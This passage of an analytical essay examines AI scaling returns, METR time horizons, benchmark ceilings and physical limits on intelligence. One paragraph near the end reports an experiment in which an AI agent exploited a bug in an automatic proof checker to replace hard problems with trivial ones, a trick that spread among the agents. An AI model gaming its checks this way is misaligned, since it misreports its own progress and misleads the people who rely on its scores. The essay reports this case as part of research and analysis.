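Hemant Shukla makes a stronger claim in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to scores on the MMLU-Pro test and treats 90% as a stand-in for human-level general intelligence. It estimates that reaching 90% takes about 10²⁵ operations, and reaching 95% takes about 5.6 times as many. On the fitted curve, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute falls from about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ operations to 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

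These figures look quite different as error rates. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, so the paper's own estimate is that 5.6 times the compute halves them. That is an exponent of about 0.4, and vastly better than a factor of a million. Suppose this rate continued for ever:

| Compute | Errors per 100 questions | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | – |
| 10 | 4.0 | 96.0% | 6.0 |
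| 100 | 1.6 | 98.4% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 99.4% | 0.9 |

Each tenfold increase removes 60% of the remaining errors, but the gains in points still shrink much as they do in the paper. Shrinking gains are therefore not evidence that improvement is stopping.

At a true wall, the error rate would stop falling, and the paper's curve does flatten near a score of 95%. The evidence for that level is thin, because Shukla anchored the curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two points can't determine where a curve levels off. Shukla also seems to use the wrong exponent, 0.34. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that exponent applies to the number of parameters, which grows with about the square root of compute in a compute-optimal model, so the exponent for compute is about 0.17. That is below the paper's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. Even if scores do stop at 95%, the cause could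 be errors in the test's answer key, which more compute would not fix.

Shukla's practical conclusion is milder than his paper's title. He expects developers to respond to limits on scale by improving designs and making better use of existing models, which is compatible with everything in the table.

### Small gains in reliability and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests hide progress because long tasks multiply small differences. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing H steps is p^H, so the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

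H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models handled the first turn almost perfectly, so a short test would have shown little difference between them. But the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy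 within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. The gains from size did not appear to diminish, but no family had more than four sizes, too few to establish a trend.

Reasoning before answering helped far more. In a version where the model had to add up many numbers in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at more than about six additions, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model at the time, reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. (A short computer program would add them all without error, so the experiment measures a weakness that a model with tools can often avoid.)

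The argument is a good reply to the scaling wall, because task length has no upper limit, but a weaker reply to the scaling paradox. When p is close to 1, the task length H that can be completed with even odds is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step, so halving the failure rate doubles the length. If failure rates fell with compute at an exponent of 0.05, doubling the length would take a million times the compute. Task length grows in proportion to compute only if the exponent for failures is about 1. The exponent for loss does not determine the exponent for failures, because loss measures the prediction of every token in ordinary text, while the failure rate counts only mistakes that spoil a task.

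### When steps are not independent

Real steps often depend on one another, in ways that can shorten or lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

A model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less susceptible. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

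A step can also get harder because the task around it is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. When the chain had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got every step right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, only 573 of 800 runs did. Runs failed much more often in the second half. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, the chance of getting all 48 right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. The actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower than that. A follow-up experiment with this model traced most of the effect on the early steps to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

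Error correction, by contrast, lets a model complete longer tasks. If a model that gets 99% of steps right corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the model has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69.

Some of the apparent dependence comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model fails at 0.1% of steps in half of all tasks and at 10% of steps in the other half. It completes about 45% of 100-step tasks and 41% of 200-step tasks. If every task had the same failure rate, it would complete only about 20% of the 200-step tasks (45% squared). Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the model becomes more reliable later in a task, although its failure rate is constant within every task.

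This is why researchers disagree about how to interpret METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fit a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human about as well as they fit METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the 80% reliability horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. It also predicts a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds.

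Ord has since accepted a later analysis in which the failure rate declines over the course of a task. That analysis and METR's differ by a factor of 20 on the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Zhao proves that a declining fit cannot establish that the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of task difficulties can produce the same curve even when the rate within each task is constant or rising. METR's data contain such a mixture. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable summary of which tasks a model can do, but a weak basis for estimating how often it will fail at a task where failure is unacceptable.

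### METR's trend and what drives it

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, also estimated growth at about tenfold a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The 3.6-month doubling time, reported in November, shows no slowdown yet.

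This is exponential growth over time, and it counts heavily against any claim that progress on such tasks has flattened. It does not measure returns to compute, because the companies were also improving their methods. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If compute explained all the growth in the horizon, a fivefold increase would lengthen it tenfold, and returns would be increasing. If Tadepalli's split of the earlier trend still holds, with 46% of the growth due to software, compute alone lengthens the horizon about 3.5-fold a year and better methods about 2.9-fold. Doubling training compute would then lengthen the horizon by about 70%, so returns would diminish only mildly. A developer with fixed compute would still see horizons nearly triple each year from better methods alone.

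The split is uncertain, and it leaves out compute at run time. Ord suspects that horizons have risen partly because developers let models use more compute on each task, which a benchmark that ignores run-time compute would not reveal. But only an enormous error would bring the exponent down to 0.05. If failures fell that slowly with compute, and methods did not improve, a tenfold longer horizon would take 10²⁰ times the compute. So either better methods account for nearly all of the increase in horizons, or small reductions in loss bring large reductions in failure. In both cases, the loss curve is a poor predictor of what models can do.

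The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, increasing the horizon by the same multiple may not always be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, do not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

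The more serious question is how far the trend extends beyond well-defined tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. For tasks requiring judgement, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

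Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not mean diminishing returns. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. Naam's better evidence is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons. If that continues, returns on real research work are lower than METR's tasks suggest, but this is only four months of data from one company.

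### Returns in use

The same technical improvement can be worth much more in one use than in another. Suppose one business processes 1,000 separate orders a day and loses $20 on each mistake, while another runs 1,000-step jobs that are worthless unless every step is right.

| Reliability per order or step | Shop's daily losses | Chance that a 1,000-step job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2,000 | almost 0 |
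| 99% | $200 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | $20 | 37% |
| 99.99% | $2 | 90% |
| 99.999% | $0.20 | 99% |

For the shop, each tenfold reduction in errors is worth a tenth as much as the one before. The second business gains almost nothing from the first reduction and a great deal from the next two. After that, it also has little left to gain unless it takes on longer jobs. METR similarly distinguishes long tasks from large amounts of work. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could be divided among many people or many copies of a model.

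As in chess, a small advantage can decide a competition, but only if rivals don't improve too. If two firms bid for a $10 million contract and the buyer always picks the better design, a design that is 1% better wins the whole contract. But if both firms double their compute and improve equally, each still wins half the time, and the buyer gets only a slightly better design. A company can therefore have good reason to pay for improvements that benefit everyone else only slightly.

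This also makes it hard to measure returns by revenue. OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year, and it presents compute as a driver of revenue. That would mean returns to compute barely diminish. Ord doubts this and thinks it more likely that rising revenue paid for more compute. In his view, ten times the compute in one of those years would not have brought ten times the revenue.

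Returns are lower where experiments take most of the time. Suppose a drug takes a year to design and six years to test, and one candidate in ten succeeds. An AI system that could design drugs instantly would shorten the process only from seven years to six. If the system also predicted results well enough to raise the success rate to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. So intelligence can still bring large returns without speeding up experiments, provided it improves the choice of which ones to run.

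Experiments are much quicker in AI research, where the best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check that finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

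## Estimating the ceiling and the limit that binds first

Returns can be high today and still end at a ceiling. Every finite budget has some maximum, so the practical questions are how far away it is and whether another limit will stop progress first.

### The claim that benchmarks are nearing the maximum

Arle's "Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis" (October 2025) argues that intelligence has an upper limit and that benchmark results are approaching it. The evidence from benchmarks matters most, because a limit could exist and still be too high for any machine to get near.

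Scores flatten near the top of one test after another, but they would also do so if ability were rising steadily, as would a chess program's chance of winning. Suppose a system's ability rises by 2 units a year, and its odds of solving a problem are *e* to the power of (ability − difficulty). Every problem on one test has a difficulty of 2, and every problem on a harder test has a difficulty of 8.

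| Year | Ability | Score on easier test | Score on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 98% | 12% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.97% | 88% |

Someone who saw only the easier test would think that progress had stopped after year 3, just as scores on the harder test began to rise. A full score means that the system can solve every problem on the test. If ability had reached a ceiling, successive models would stop improving on tests where many problems were still unsolved, even with more compute and better methods.

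In 2026, however, AI systems did work that no benchmark contains, even as their scores kept approaching the maximum. Genewein and colleagues name tests of science, software engineering and advanced mathematics that models are quickly saturating, but they also list work outside such tests. AI constructed a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an external force, can become infinite in a finite time. It translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It also found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A benchmark with an answer key can't include an open mathematical problem, because nobody has the answer yet.

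SuperARC tests how well a system can compress data by finding the patterns in it. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that leading language models often reach similar levels on it. This looks better for Arle, but the same announcement describes the models as still far from superintelligence, so they were not clustering near the top. Companies that build models in similar ways from similar data would probably get similar scores at any level of ability.

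François Chollet expects a ceiling for a different reason. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes little difference. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single number like height but thinks the post is mostly wrong. A bound on the ratio does seem plausible, since no learner can extract more information from data than the data contain, but it doesn't limit total output. If an engine turns 40% of its fuel's energy into work and the best possible engine would manage 60%, better design can increase the work from the same fuel by at most half, but ten engines still do ten times the work of one.

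### Brains as a precedent

Biological intelligence may be close to a physical limit. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes the trade-offs between size, speed, noise and energy use in neurons.

An axon is the fibre that carries a neuron's signals. Doubling its width doubles its energy use but speeds up the signals by only about 40%. At that rate, doubling the signal speed takes an axon four times as wide, which uses four times the energy and fills 16 times the volume. Thicker axons also push the neurons further apart, so the signals have further to travel.

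Making axons thinner saves space and energy but adds noise. Neurons produce signals with ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open by accident. Stiffer valves would be more reliable but take more energy to open, so neurons use many loose ones, whose errors average out. This works less well in a thin axon, which has room for only a few. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

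Even so, Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit, and expects diminishing returns instead. Those returns depend on the brain's design, so a pattern found in one group of animals may not hold for brains in general. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60% more neurons, because its neurons are larger. In primates most neurons stay about the same size, so doubling the mass roughly doubles the number. If both patterns continued, a hundredfold increase in neurons would take about 900 times the brain mass in rodents but only 100 times in primates.

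### Which constraints a machine shares

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Machines avoid both limits. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 5 million brains. A data centre can also be as large as its owner can afford, although a larger machine has to remove more heat and signals take longer to cross it.

Slow signals are mainly a biological problem too. The fastest axons carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, so crossing 15 centimetres of brain takes about 1.5 milliseconds. In that time, a signal in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres.

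Machines share the brain's problems with noise and wiring. Transistors, like ion channels, need enough energy to keep heat from switching them at random. *Scientific American* attributes 80% of the human cortex's energy use to communication, and *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, points out that brains and processors are both mostly wiring by volume and lose energy along it. If brains are close to the limit for that kind of wiring, conventional chips can't become vastly more efficient than brains at the same work. But engineers, unlike evolution, can switch to a different technology instead of modifying existing parts.

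The comparison also shows how much room present AI has to improve. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, note that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime with orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI. So even if brains are near a limit on intelligence per joule, present AI systems are not.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that physics allows minds to run far faster than ours. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about 100 times. If a machine needed 1,000 consecutive transistor steps to do the work of one neural signal, it could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares regard 1,000 steps as a generous allowance, but they leave out the calculation a neuron does before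 it fires, because nobody knows how many steps that takes.

A machine that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain seems physically possible. It would do a millisecond of brain activity in 100 nanoseconds, which is long enough for light to travel 30 metres. If it used as little energy per step as a brain, it would need 200 kilowatts. If it used 1,000 times as much, it would need 200 megawatts, which is within reach of a large data centre. However, nobody knows how to build such a machine, and current models are limited mostly by memory bandwidth, not by how fast transistors switch.

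### How much better prediction could get

Some sceptics think the world limits what intelligence can achieve. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will best achieve a goal. He then considers an argument, which he finds in the work of Anderson and Lawrence, that extra intelligence would bring little benefit past some point. On this argument, looking further ahead means considering exponentially more possibilities, and small measurement errors grow over time.

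Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how both can be true. No predictor can be right more than 60% of the time on average, and always guessing heads achieves that. Someone who guesses heads on a random 60% of throws, as people tend to do, is right only 52% of the time. The possible improvement is just eight percentage points, but with $1 bets at even odds it raises the average profit from 4 cents to 20 cents a throw.

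Evidence about human experts gives some idea of where machines might improve on them. Sotala cites a 1992 review by Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions that perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists among those that perform badly. People in the first group tend to repeat similar tasks and learn quickly whether they were right. An AI system could learn from decades of parole records at once, so slow feedback would hinder it less. But if reoffending depends mostly on events after release, even the best possible forecast may be only slightly better than a parole officer's. Past records alone may not show whether parole officers perform badly because feedback is slow or because reoffending is hard to predict at release.

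### Why a plateau near human level looks unlikely

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. They argue that digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power, and that people can't gain these advantages however much computing power they have. Digital systems can read several books in seconds, hold far more in working memory and think faster on better hardware. A company can also make exact copies of a trained system, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their parameters.

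A large group of systems could therefore exceed the ceiling for one system. Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent only if it beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and did so in about a tenth of the time. They think many human-level systems might reach this bar together, but they don't know for what share of problems that would work. Tasks that can't be divided into parts would gain least from using many systems.

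Lawrence doubts that high bandwidth is purely an advantage. He argues that people exchange information so slowly that they have to compress it into general concepts, and that machines may not need to develop such concepts. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human concepts, but are unsure whether that is enough.

They also list limits that would apply to any superintelligence:

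- the physical bounds on computation, such as the speed of light
- the time that real-world experiments take, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them
- the time, energy and materials needed to build things
- incomplete information and imprecise measurements
- computational hardness
- questions that no algorithm or proof can settle.

These limits are firm, but we can rarely use them to work out whether a particular achievement is possible. Genewein and colleagues say that the limits don't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

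### Where the ceilings might be

Ord thinks that discussions of self-improving AI too often assume that progress would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. The available energy and matter, the type of hardware, the type of algorithm or the training data could end improvement much earlier. Flaws in the AI that started the process could also stall it. Two such processes could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence.

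Ord distinguishes these ceilings from limits on how fast ability can grow, such as a minimum time for each round of improvement. The first five rows of the table come from Ord's list, and the rest are limits that Genewein and colleagues discuss. The distances are rough estimates.

| Limit | Distance from present systems | What would relax it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Unknown, and different for each task | Experiments and better measurements | Caps performance on a task |
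| Energy and matter | Many orders of magnitude | Expansion beyond the solar system | Caps total computation |
| Conventional silicon | About 70-fold in operations per joule | Another kind of hardware | Caps efficiency |
| Neural networks | Unknown | A different kind of algorithm | Caps ability for a given amount of compute |
| Training data | A few years for human-written text | Simulations, AI-generated data and practice | Slows progress and may cap some skills |
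| Feedback on answers | Probably already binding where answers are hard to check | Reliable automatic grading | May cap skills that are hard to grade |
| Experiments and construction | Already binding in fields such as drug testing | Simulation and better choice of experiments | Slows progress |
| Money, chips and electricity | Already binding | Higher revenue and more efficient methods | Slows progress |
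| Regulation or a deliberate pause | Depends on politics | A change of policy | Can do either |

Estimates of the more distant limits are little better than guesses. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and better chip technology by about six more. If software tripled effective compute each year, those 13 orders of magnitude would take about 27 years. But Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before then.

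*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that the brain's learning algorithm could be improved a further 3- to 30-fold. One reader reasonably asks why the figure could not be 300-fold or 3 million-fold, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The same uncertainty applies to neural networks, so the table gives no number for them.

### Which limit binds now

A limit binds if relaxing it alone would improve the result. Suppose a model's ability at a task is the lowest of three limits: 40 set by compute, 100 by data and 25 by training feedback. Feedback binds first, so doubling the compute limit changes nothing. If the feedback limit doubles to 50, ability rises to 40 and compute becomes the binding limit. Real inputs can partly replace one another, so the change is less abrupt, but the same test applies.

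By that test, feedback is probably the binding limit on many skills that require judgement. The recent acceleration has been mainly in programming and mathematics, and the same models, running on the same chips, have improved less at tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Ord points out that even a system with unlimited effective compute might level off at tasks whose results are hard to rate. The evidence is not conclusive, because judgement may instead depend on knowledge that people rarely write down, in which case data would be the binding limit.

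Good feedback also gets harder to provide as systems become more capable. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical statements. One agent found that a bug in the automatic checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread through the group. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they could not stop it. If developers trained a model on scores like these, it would learn to exploit the checker rather than prove theorems.

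Money, chips and electricity limit nearly everything developers do, but a shortage would slow progress rather than stop it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, because hardware investment grows about 2.5-fold, computing power per dollar 1.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If investment stopped growing, the other two would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, so a tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of about a year. The real slowdown would probably be larger, since finding better algorithms also takes compute.

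Training data could soon become the binding limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Training repeatedly on a model's own unfiltered output can make it worse. Developers can partly avoid these problems by having a model search for better answers than it would normally give, then training the next model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level this way, but every game ended with a clear result. In fields without such a clear result, this method is soon limited by a shortage of feedback on which answers are better.

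Data and algorithms may also be less separate than they appear in the table. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the progress usually credited to better algorithms might come from better data. If so, a shortage of good data would also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency.

It is hardest to judge whether neural networks themselves are close to a limit. Genewein and colleagues note that the performance of today's models levels off fairly soon as they are given more compute to answer a question, and that the models still struggle to learn continually. They also discuss an "abstraction barrier", suggesting that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never reach the theory of relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. AI's new mathematical proofs weaken this argument only a little, since mathematicians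 had already stated many of the problems and supplied most of the concepts. A system can also get stuck because every route to improvement would first make it worse. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization*, call the result a "dynamic intelligence ceiling", but say that it is not an absolute limit on capability.

The ultimate physical bounds and the limits of intelligence itself are very unlikely to be the first limits to stop general progress. The limits of intelligence do already apply to simple tasks such as noughts and crosses, where no player can improve on perfect play. The efficiency limit of conventional silicon comes sooner, but it is still probably more than a decade away at the present rate of improvement.

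### How much warning a ceiling would give

Steady growth is only weak evidence that a ceiling is far away. In the standard model of growth towards a ceiling, the logistic curve, the growth rate is

k × (1 − A/K)

where A is the present level, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate without one. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would otherwise be, which nobody could detect in noisy data. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% slower, and at half the ceiling it is 50% slower.

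METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. If they were following a logistic curve towards a ceiling, the doubling time would be 4 months at a tenth of the ceiling and 7.2 months at half of it. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it would take about a year.
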